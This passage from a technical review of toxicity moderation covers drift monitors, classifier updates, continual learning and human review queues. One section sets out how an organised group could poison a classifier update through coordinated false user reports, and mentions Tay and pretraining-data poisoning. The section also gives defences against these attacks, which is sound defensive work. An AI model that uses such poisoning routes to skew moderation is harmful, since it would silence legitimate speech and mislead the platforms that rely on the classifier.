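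The test was unusually hard for the method because every calibration example was harmless and every new one was harmful. Weighting harmless examples differently can't directly show how the classifier treats harmful ones. Leong also didn't measure how often the classifiers abstained. High coverage alone doesn't show that a system is useful, since a system that always keeps both labels has a coverage of 1 but sends every comment to a person.

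A builder can detect the silent failure by recording how many weights are at the minimum or by computing the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For 300 weights of 0.1, the effective sample size is 30²/3, or 300, the same as without reweighting. After a real change, a value that close to the full sample size suggests that the reweighting isn't working.

### Five monitors for toxic comments

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine drift detection with updates to a toxicity classifier. In one test, a classifier trained on earlier Civil Comments had to classify comments from 2017. In the other, a classifier trained on Jigsaw's toxic comments had to classify DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to be difficult for classifiers.

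The system has five monitors, two of which produce two measurements each. An alarm goes off if any measurement exceeds its threshold. In the table, the values in bold triggered an alarm.

| Monitor | Measurement | Needs labels | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global text | Jensen-Shannon distance between letter sequences | No | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Identity attacks | Change in their share | Yes | 0.005 | **+0.033** | No labels |
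| Identity attacks | Change in their average score | Yes | 0.01 | **+0.031** | No labels |
| Uncertainty | Change in average entropy | No | 0.03 | +0.007 | **+0.219** |
| Toxic risk | Change in average toxicity score | No | 0.03 | −0.001 | **+0.141** |
| Toxic risk | Change in the share predicted toxic | No | Not stated | −0.001 | **+0.165** |
| Missed toxicity | Change in the share of all comments that are toxic but missed | Yes | 0.005 | **+0.012** | **+0.131** |

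The global text monitor never triggered an alarm, although missed toxicity rose by 1.2 percentage points on Civil Comments and 13.1 on DynaHate. Xin and colleagues conclude that platforms need to monitor harm as well as general changes in the text. That conclusion is reasonable, but the result also depends on the alarm threshold of 0.30. Even switching to a completely different dataset didn't produce a distance that large. Comparing two random samples of old comments would show how large the distance is when nothing has changed, and the threshold could be set just above that.

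On Civil Comments, only the monitors that need labels triggered an alarm, so a platform without fresh labels would have noticed nothing. Xin and colleagues suggest substitutes such as delayed moderator decisions or disagreement between models, but they didn't test any. A platform could instead have people label a small random sample every week.

Missed toxicity can also rise when the classifier hasn't become worse. If it catches 85% of toxic comments, and their share of all comments rises from 10% to 20%, missed toxicity rises from 1.5% to 3%. This increase of 1.5 percentage points is three times the change needed for an alarm. A platform should therefore report recall along with missed toxicity.

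Any of the seven measurements can trigger an alarm, so false alarms are more likely than with a single measurement. If each had a 2% chance of a false alarm and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 13%. Xin and colleagues don't report how often the rule triggers on unchanged comments.

### Choosing 800 comments for an update

After an alarm, Xin and colleagues update the classifier with 800 recent comments, chosen mainly because the classifier is likely to get them wrong:

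- 280 toxic comments with the lowest toxicity scores.
- 200 comments with identity attacks that the classifier is likely to miss.
- 200 harmless comments with the highest toxicity scores.
- 120 comments about which the classifier is least certain.

If the data have no identity labels, other high-ranking comments fill those 200 places. The update uses LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains only small added matrices and the output layer.

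On Civil Comments, the update raised recall on toxic comments from 0.845 to 0.878. The share of harmless comments wrongly flagged, calculated from the published accuracy figures, stayed at about 21%, so the update was a modest improvement. On DynaHate, recall rose from 0.711 to 0.852, but the calculated share of harmless comments wrongly flagged also rose, from about 63% to 71%, and the average F1 over the two classes hardly changed (0.533 to 0.534). The updated classifier labelled 60% of DynaHate texts correctly, compared with about 55% if it had labelled every text toxic.

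Some of the gain on DynaHate may also have come from the cut-off. The team used old comments to choose the original classifier's cut-off and new comments to choose the updated classifier's, aiming for a recall of 0.85 each time. The updated classifier's recall was almost exactly 0.85. The comparison did not include the original classifier with a cut-off chosen on new comments. If it also reached 0.85 with about as many false alarms as the updated one, the platform could change the cut-off without training anything.

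As a comparison, the team updated the same classifier with 800 randomly chosen comments, half of them toxic. The results of this comparison are inconsistent. Missed toxicity must equal (1 − recall) multiplied by the share of toxic comments in the test set, so readers can calculate that share from the published figures. It should be the same for every method tested on the same comments.

| Test set | Update | Recall | Missed toxicity | Implied toxic share |
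|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | None | 0.8453 | 0.0773 | 50% |
| Civil Comments | Random | 0.8501 | 0.0499 | 33% |
| Civil Comments | Selected | 0.8777 | 0.0611 | 50% |
| DynaHate | None | 0.7107 | 0.1594 | 55% |
| DynaHate | Random | 0.8171 | 0.0787 | 43% |
| DynaHate | Selected | 0.8523 | 0.0813 | 55% |

Either some of the figures for the random update are wrong, or they come from different test comments. Either way, the claim that selected comments work better than random ones is doubtful. The comparison between the selected update and no update isn't affected, because those rows agree.

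The method needs more than 800 labels, because someone has to find out which comments are toxic before picking the toxic ones with the lowest scores. On DynaHate, the team had 3,000 labelled texts, set aside half for choosing the cut-off, and picked the 800 from the other 1,500. Finding toxic comments would take more work on a platform where they are rare.

### Detecting campaigns and checking a repair

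In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) estimate how likely each of a classifier's decisions is to be wrong, using two small logistic models called probes. Both take the numbers in the classifier's final layer as input. One checks comments the classifier called safe for missed violations, and the other checks those it called unsafe for false alarms. If a probe estimates that a decision has less than a 0.5 chance of being correct, the system reverses it. The method requires access to the classifier's internals and labelled examples of the platform's own policy.

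For monitoring, the system counts how often that chance falls below 0.5 and below 0.95, and raises an alarm when either count stays above its usual level. This needs no new labels. The team tested it with Llama Guard 3 on prompts and chatbot responses, adding one of ten kinds of harm missing from the probes' training data. The first 2,000 items were ordinary, and over the next 19,000 the share containing the added harm rose steadily from 0 to 30%.

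The monitor detected the campaign in all 100 runs. At the first alarm, the median campaign share was 11.5%, and about 420 campaign items had arrived. The monitor also raised a false alarm on 14 of 90 streams without a campaign. A KS test on the classifier's ordinary scores also detected all 100 campaigns, at a median share of 13.4%, with no false alarms on the same 90 streams. The probes offer little advantage over this simpler test for detection alone. Their main benefit is that the platform can repair them quickly without retraining the classifier.

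After an alarm, people label 300 recent items, half for retraining the probes and half for calibrating their probabilities. They also label a separate set of 300 to decide whether to accept the repair. The repair passes if, compared with before the campaign, recall has fallen by no more than five percentage points and the share of safe items blocked has risen by no more than five. If it fails, people label another 300 items for retraining, up to four times in all.

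This worked in 79 of 100 runs, using a median of 600 labels. But recall on the separate set improved in only 44 of the 79 accepted repairs, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight, with a median gain of 1.4 points. An update can be accepted without improving anything if the old probes were already good enough.

The check is also imprecise. One set of 300 items contained only 47 unsafe ones, so each missed item lowered recall by 2.1 points. At a recall of 0.77, the standard error is about six points, which is larger than the five-point tolerance, so a repair can pass or fail by chance. In one run, the original classifier with retrained probes failed on the 300 items but passed on a larger set of 2,820. Recall would be even less precise for reader comments if 1% were toxic, because a random sample of 300 would contain only about three toxic ones. A platform should therefore set a target for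 the number of toxic comments in the test set and measure false alarms on a separate random sample.

Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier itself in only one of the runs that the probes couldn't repair. Its recall rose by 6.3 points, but the share of safe items it blocked rose from 4.7% to 7.5%. Retraining the probes afterwards brought that share down to about 3%.

In another experiment, the team ran five sequences of campaigns, adding each campaign to the monitor's reference data after a successful repair. Two sequences ended when a new campaign caused no alarm. By then, 54% of the reference data in one sequence and 43% in the other came from earlier campaigns, and the new campaign no longer stood out. The team collected new labels only after an alarm, so nobody could tell whether the missed campaign had done any harm. This is another reason to label a small random sample even when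 there is no alarm.

### Learning new insults without forgetting old ones

An update can make a classifier worse at recognising abuse it used to catch. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes how neural networks can rapidly lose earlier knowledge when they learn something new. Training adjusts the same weights that stored the old knowledge. If the new comments contain no threats, for example, nothing in the training preserves the classifier's ability to recognise threats. Kang and colleagues saw this effect when they taught a classifier one disguise pattern after another.

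The simplest protection is to train again on all the old and new comments together. This can be expensive, and privacy rules may prevent a platform from keeping every comment. A cheaper method, called replay, keeps a small sample of old comments and mixes it into each update. In Senarath and Purohit (2025), in *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*, training minimises

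(average loss on new comments) + λ × (average loss on old comments)

With 800 new comments, 200 old ones and λ = 1, the two groups count equally, so each old comment has four times the weight of a new one. A larger λ helps the classifier retain what it has learned but makes it harder for it to learn new insults.

The sample has a fixed size, so it holds fewer comments from each period as time passes. A store of 1,000 comments has room for 500 from each of two periods but only 100 from each of ten. Senarath and Purohit add variants of the stored examples by swapping in related words from Wiktionary, whose volunteers add slang faster than experts update ordinary dictionaries. They report that this works better than replay alone on three datasets. The replacement has to match the word's meaning in context. In their example, "Oreo" can be a biscuit or a racial insult, and replacing the insult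 with "cookie" would produce a nonsensical comment that is still labeled hateful.

Replay can also preserve outdated labels. If the store contains "you should go and touch grass" from 2015 with the label "harmless", every update trains the classifier on the old meaning again. Moderators should relabel the stored comments from time to time, starting with those whose label differs from the updated classifier's prediction.

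Gradual updates may also undo work on fairness. *HateDebias* (2024) compared hate speech models trained to reduce several kinds of bias one after another with models trained to reduce them all at once. The models trained on one bias at a time tended to end up more biased. This result concerns the methods of that time, but a platform can easily check for the same effect before accepting an update. It can test the old and new versions of the classifier on old abuse, recent abuse, and harmless comments that mention often-attacked groups, and keep the old version in case the new one does worse.

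If the novelty detector uses the classifier's own embeddings, each classifier update changes them, so the builder has to embed the reference set again and reset the threshold.

### When users supply the training data

Hostile users can mistrain a classifier that learns from its users. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because users had provoked it into posting offensive tweets. In *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024), a moderator liked the idea of letting communities correct a toxicity model but saw that people could deliberately give it bad data. She expected that some communities would mark everything they disagreed with as not hateful.

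Updating a classifier on its likely errors makes it more vulnerable to false reports. Suppose a platform uses 10,000 user reports as labels, and an organised group has falsely reported 300 harmless comments about a religious festival as toxic. These are only 3% of the reports, but they combine a toxic label with a very low toxicity score, which is what DriftGuard's rule selects. They could fill all 280 places for missed toxic comments, or 35% of the update, and train the classifier to treat talking about the festival as abusive.

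The safest defence is to have trained moderators label the comments used in an update, and to treat user reports only as suggestions for which comments to label. A platform can also limit how many comments written or reported by any one account go into an update. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) recommends similar measures for web pages used to train language models. These include treating user comments separately from the rest of a page, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to find newly added material.

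The comments used to accept or reject an update should come from people who did not supply any of the training labels. Even a trustworthy test set can miss a narrow attack, because a random sample may contain no comments about the festival. To check for such an attack, the builder can score a large collection of old comments before and after the update and read the ones whose scores changed most. If the scores of harmless comments about the festival have jumped from 0.05 to 0.80, the builder can reject the update and find out who reported those comments.

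## Sending uncertain comments to human reviewers

After a detector flags a comment, the platform can publish it, remove it or ask a person to decide. If a person will decide, the platform must also choose whether to show the comment in the meantime. Reviewers have time for only a small share of comments, so the order in which they read them matters a lot.

### What each decision costs

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives each option an expected cost. If p is the chance that a comment is toxic, the costs are:

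- Publish: C_miss × p
- Remove: C_wrong × (1 − p)
- Ask a person: C_review

Yadav's main experiment assigns a loss of 5 to missing a toxic comment, 1 to wrongly removing a harmless one, and 0.5 to a human review. If the probability p that a comment is toxic is 0.3, the expected loss is 1.5 for publishing it, 0.7 for removing it and 0.5 for sending it to a reviewer, so the platform should send it to a reviewer. Publishing has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.1, and removing has the lowest when p is above 0.5.

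None of this accounts for the harm done while a comment waits for a reviewer. Suppose an hour of visible abuse does five times as much harm as an hour in which a harmless comment is hidden. If p is the probability that a comment is abusive, hiding it until review does less expected harm than leaving it up when 5p > 1 − p, or p > 1/6. The platform would therefore leave up a comment with p = 0.12 but hide one with p = 0.3.

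When the review budget is limited, comments are ranked by a review score instead of being considered separately, and reviewers work through them in that order. Once the budget runs out, the remaining comments get automatic decisions, even where human review would have cost less.

### Three queues for the same five comments

The scores below are invented. Uncertainty is p(1 − p). Expected cost is the smaller of 5p and 1 − p, which is the platform's expected loss if it makes the better automatic decision. Numbers in brackets show each comment's place in the queue.

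| Comment | Toxicity score p | Novelty | Uncertainty | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's a braw day the day" (Scots for "it's a lovely day today") | 0.04 | 0.90 (1) | 0.04 (5) | 0.20 (4) |
| "What a complete grelbin" | 0.10 | 0.80 (2) | 0.09 (3) | 0.50 (2) |
| "Typical snowflake, crying again" | 0.20 | 0.30 (3) | 0.16 (2) | 0.80 (1) |
| "Well, aren't you clever" | 0.55 | 0.10 (4) | 0.25 (1) | 0.45 (3) |
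| "You are an idiot" | 0.95 | 0.05 (5) | 0.05 (4) | 0.05 (5) |

If a moderator has time to review only two comments, ranking by novelty selects the remark about the weather and the new insult. Ranking by uncertainty selects the sarcastic comment and "snowflake", and ranking by expected loss selects "snowflake" and the new insult.

Yadav compared several queues on 142,658 Civil Comments, using a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The share of raters who called a comment toxic served as the true p. Yadav scored each queue by the area under the risk-coverage curve, with cost as the risk, so lower scores are better.

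| Order of the queue | Area |
|---|---|
| Ideal order | 0.417 |
| Uncertainty, from the model's raw scores | 0.504 |
| Expected cost, from recalibrated scores | 0.505 |
| Random order | 0.546 |
| Uncertainty, from recalibrated scores | 0.554 |

Recalibrating the model's scores made the uncertainty queue, which sends reviewers the comments scored closest to 0.5, worse than a random queue. The raw scores were far too high, and a raw score of 0.5 corresponded to only 24% of raters calling the comment toxic. Before recalibration, the queue therefore happened to pick comments that about 1/6 of raters would call toxic, where an automatic decision has the highest expected loss. After recalibration, a score of 0.5 meant that about half of raters found the comment toxic. Removing such a comment has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as reviewing it, so sending it to a reviewer doesn't reduce the loss.

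A platform with calibrated scores should therefore rank comments directly by expected cost. This evidence comes from one author and one unnamed vendor's model, and Yadav didn't test a novelty score.

Novelty could still improve the estimate of p. Suppose that in a labelled sample, 8% of familiar comments with a toxicity score of about 0.10 are toxic, compared with 30% of unfamiliar ones. The expected loss from an automatic decision is 0.40 for a familiar comment and 0.70 for an unfamiliar one. The new insult moves up the queue because comments like it are often misclassified, whereas a novelty queue would move it up just because it is new.

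### CoToMoD: classifier and moderators as one system

Kivlichan and colleagues call their 2021 benchmark CoToMoD, short for Collaborative Toxicity Moderation in the Wild. About 200,000 Wikipedia comments supply the training and test data, and one million news-site comments stand in for deployment. The benchmark measures how well a classifier and its moderators perform together when moderators can review only a share α of the comments. Its main measures are:

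- Review efficiency: the share of reviewed comments that the classifier would have got wrong.
- Collaborative accuracy: the share of all comments that end up with the right label.
- Collaborative AUROC: the AUROC for telling toxic from harmless comments, with every reviewed comment counted as correctly classified.

If reviewers are always right, the first two are related by

collaborative accuracy = classifier accuracy + α × review efficiency

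Suppose a classifier gets 92% of 1,000 comments right and moderators review 50 of them, so α is 0.05. If the classifier got 20 of those 50 wrong, review efficiency is 0.4 and collaborative accuracy is 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.4, or 94%.

The team compared a single BERT model, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of BERT models, SNGP (the output layer that takes distance into account) and an ensemble of SNGP models. They trained one version of each with the usual loss and another with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples. On Wikipedia comments, every version had an AUROC of about 0.97. The table gives results on the news-site comments, with the usual loss before each arrow and focal loss after it. Error AUPRC measures how well a model's uncertainty ranks its mistakes ahead of its correct answers.

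| Method | AUROC for toxicity | Error AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Single BERT | 0.780 → 0.801 | 0.358 → 0.302 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.781 → 0.801 | 0.371 → 0.319 |
| Ensemble | 0.785 → 0.804 | 0.348 → 0.304 |
| SNGP | 0.770 → 0.800 | 0.366 → 0.318 |
| SNGP ensemble | 0.775 → 0.800 | 0.366 → 0.321 |

The five methods differ little. Focal loss made every model better at recognising toxic comments but worse at ranking its mistakes as more uncertain than its correct predictions. All the models lost nearly 0.2 in AUROC on the news sites, yet their accuracy rose, from about 92% to 96% for the single BERT model. Accuracy rose because only 2.5% of the news-site comments were toxic, so a model that labelled every comment harmless would have been 97.5% accurate. Kivlichan and colleagues therefore prefer collaborative AUROC to collaborative accuracy.

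The order in which comments were reviewed mattered more than the choice of model. The team compared ranking by uncertainty with the common practice of reviewing the comments with the highest toxicity scores first. They tested review budgets of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of comments and graphed the results for each. The table shows which order did better for models trained with the usual loss.

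| Measure | Wikipedia comments | News-site comments |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative AUROC | Uncertainty at every budget | Uncertainty at every budget |
| Collaborative accuracy | Uncertainty up to about 10%, then toxicity | Uncertainty up to about 5%, then toxicity |
| Share of the classifier's errors caught | Uncertainty up to about 15% | Uncertainty up to about 2% |

Ranking by uncertainty raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, but raised collaborative AUROC by only about 0.01. A large gain in efficiency can have a small effect on the whole system because reviewers see only a small share of the comments. By the formula, a 30-point gain adds 0.03 points to collaborative accuracy at a review budget of 0.1%, 0.3 points at 1% and 1.5 points at 5%.

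Ranking by toxicity catches up at larger budgets because the classifiers wrongly flag more comments than they miss. At those budgets, moderators can read nearly every flagged comment and correct most of the false alarms. Toxic comments are rarer on the news sites, so a smaller budget is enough there.

Later work has questioned two of CoToMoD's assumptions. Its accuracy measure counts a missed threat and a wrongly removed joke as equal mistakes, and Yadav's results show that the best order can change when one does more harm than the other. It also assumes that reviewers always know the right label, although they disagree and make mistakes.

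### When people disagree about the label

A comment that divides readers may need a person's judgement even if the classifier is confident about it. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to predict both a comment's label and how much raters disagreed about it. They define disagreement as

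d = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|

where a is the share of raters who called the comment toxic. If seven of ten did, d is 0.6. If five did, d is 1, and if all ten did, it is 0.

With conformal prediction, the system then sends a comment to a moderator if the classifier can't rule out either label or if the comment may be too divisive. The second condition is met when the top of the range of plausible values for d exceeds a limit the moderators choose.

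The ranges were very wide. With one of the better versions, a predicted disagreement of 0.5 had a range of about 0.18 to 0.82, so it was little help in predicting whether people would agree. When the team set the limit to catch 85% of the divisive comments, most versions also flagged 55% to 65% of the others.

Learning to predict disagreement improved the classifier only slightly, raising F1 from 71.6 to at most 72.5 and review efficiency from 0.408 to at most 0.420. The test was unlike ordinary moderation, because the team kept only comments with at least ten raters, and 39% of those were toxic. The conformal guarantee fails when the distribution changes, so an OOD alarm also casts doubt on that guarantee.

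Some classifiers' confidence identifies divisive comments better than others'. Yadav tested how well confidence picked out the quarter of 435 comments with the most disagreement. Perspective API had an AUROC of 0.748, although it had been trained on Civil Comments, and the cheap general model had 0.562. Asking the general model about six narrower categories, such as insults and threats, and measuring its uncertainty about each raised its AUROC to 0.607, still below Perspective's. On hate speech from another platform, this method did little better than guessing (0.52).

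*Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) compares five reasoning traces that language models produce for the same comment and tests whether the traces' similarity helps find comments people disagree about. It treats high disagreement only as a proxy for review priority, since raters can also disagree because some made mistakes.

Sending only uncertain comments to reviewers will miss some of a model's mistakes. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, ran four open-weight language models, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, on four moderation datasets. The models became less certain as annotators disagreed more, which supports using uncertainty to find divisive comments. But the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones in their "ghost predictions", which are labels that none of the annotators had chosen.

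The models also diverged more from some demographic groups of annotators than from others. Lai and colleagues suggest using their method to send uncertain comments to the reviewers whose judgement the model is least likely to reproduce. This would give the platform information that the model lacks, but they don't test it in a working queue.

### Reviewers who get tired

If reviewers make mistakes, the earlier formula becomes

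collaborative accuracy = classifier accuracy + α × (review efficiency − reviewers' error rate)

In the example with 1,000 comments, final accuracy falls from 94% to 93.5% if reviewers get 10% of the 50 comments wrong. Review does harm when reviewers make more mistakes on the queue than the classifier would have. This can happen with a novelty queue. The sentiment classifier described earlier was wrong on only 5.6% of the unfamiliar Yelp reviews, so a reviewer who got 10% of them wrong would have done worse than the classifier.

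Learning to defer trains a model to take the reviewer's accuracy into account. The model has an output for each label and one more for "defer", and ideally it defers at time t when

P(reviewer is right at time t) ≥ P(the model's best label is right)

Most earlier methods assume that the reviewer's accuracy stays constant. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* drops that assumption. In its hate speech experiment, the model sorts 24,783 tweets into hate speech, offensive language and neither. The tweets arrive in blocks of ten, and the accuracy of a simulated reviewer changes within each block in one of three ways:

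- Steady decline: from 100% on the first tweet to 55% on the tenth.
- Warm-up, then fatigue: from 85% up to about 98%, then down to 60%.
- Practice: from 65% up to about 94%.

The classifier alone is about 88% accurate. Under steady decline, the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier for the first three tweets and less accurate from the fourth onward. An ordinary deferral model has no information about a tweet's position in the block, so it can't adjust for this decline. The researchers compared it with a model that has a separate deferral rule for each position, and with a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of earlier tweets and of whether the reviewer got the deferred ones right. The table gives the combined accuracy of the model and reviewer.

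| Deferral model | Steady decline | Warm-up, then fatigue | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.7% | 91.1% | 93.0% |
| Separate rule for each position | 91.6% | 92.4% | 93.4% |
| Recurrent network | 92.1% | 92.5% | 93.9% |

The recurrent network gained about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points over ordinary deferral. This was a smaller improvement than the first step, in which ordinary deferral gained at least 2.7 points over the classifier alone.

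Real moderation differs from this test in several ways. The simulated reviewer's accuracy depends only on a tweet's position, while real people find some tweets harder than others. Few moderators would go from perfect to barely better than chance within ten tweets. The reviewer also followed the same pattern in training and testing, so the model could learn when to stop deferring without using any feedback about the reviewer. In a related experiment on photographs, withholding all feedback about the reviewer's correctness lowered performance by at most 0.36 points.

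The rule also has no review budget. To supply the feedback, a platform would have to check some of its moderators' decisions. The researchers warn that employers could use the records of these checks to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for deferral decisions. A simpler precaution is to give moderators regular breaks and have a second person check a sample of decisions from each hour of a shift.

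A platform could also send uncertain comments to a larger language model before sending them to a person. Yadav's test gives little support for this. On 56 comments, 14 leading models had AUROCs between 0.840 and 0.905, compared with 0.829 for the cheap model, and only the best was significantly better. But with so few comments, the test could easily have missed a useful difference.

### Who waits for review

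A review queue for novel comments is likely to delay comments from dialect speakers and small communities more than others, because their language is rare in most reference sets. This follows from how novelty scores work, but a limited search found no study that measured a novelty detector's false alarms by dialect.

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 harmless comments a day, 200 of them in Scots. The detector flags 50% of the Scots comments and 4% of the rest, or 492 in total. The overall rate of 4.9% looks acceptable, but it hides the much higher rate for Scots. If the platform holds each flagged comment for six hours, the average delay is three hours for Scots comments and about 14 minutes for the rest.

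Ranking by uncertainty can harm the same people in a different way. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that a classifier may learn to associate a dialect with toxicity and then be confidently wrong about reclaimed slurs or replies that challenge abuse. The platform removes such comments without human review. Yadav also warns that ranking by confidence can hide satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language from reviewers.

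Sending these comments to a member of the community helps only if its members agree about them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a different paper from the *IYKYK* on extremists' language, argues that automated moderation doesn't capture communities' varied attitudes to reclaimed language. Its researchers expected members of the same community to disagree often about whether a text containing a slur is hateful. They also cite work in which amateur annotators labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both groups had training. A platform may therefore need several experienced reviewers from the community for each comment, which takes more time.

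Group-wise thresholds address unequal delays more directly. The builder sets a separate novelty threshold for each community so that the detector flags 5% of harmless comments in each. In the example, flagged comments in Scots fall from 100 to 10 while others rise from 392 to 490, so the total hardly changes.

However, the platform has to know which group a comment belongs to. This is easy for a separate forum, but identifying a dialect requires another classifier, which will make its own mistakes. Small groups also provide few comments for setting a threshold. A 5% false-alarm rate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points when measured on 200 harmless comments, and nearly five points when measured on 20. A higher threshold also lets through more new abuse aimed at members of the group, and outsiders could imitate the group's language to have the higher threshold applied to their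 comments.

With a broader reference set, the detector raises fewer false alarms. In a random sample of 40,000 comments, a community that writes 0.02% of the platform's comments would contribute about eight. The builder could instead collect 1,000 from each community. At 30 seconds a comment, checking them for abuse would take a little over eight hours per community, and the builder would have to repeat some of this work as the language changes. Abuse in the dialect would then also resemble the reference set more closely, so the platform would depend more on a toxicity classifier that may have been trained on little of that dialect.

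A platform can also reduce the harm from each false alarm by publishing unfamiliar comments with low toxicity scores while they wait for review. However, a new insult then stays visible until a reviewer reads it. To decide whether this is worthwhile, the platform can record how long each community's held comments wait and what share of them reviewers publish. If reviewers publish 98% of held comments in Scots but only 60% of the others, holding comments in Scots delays a lot of harmless speech and stops very little abuse.
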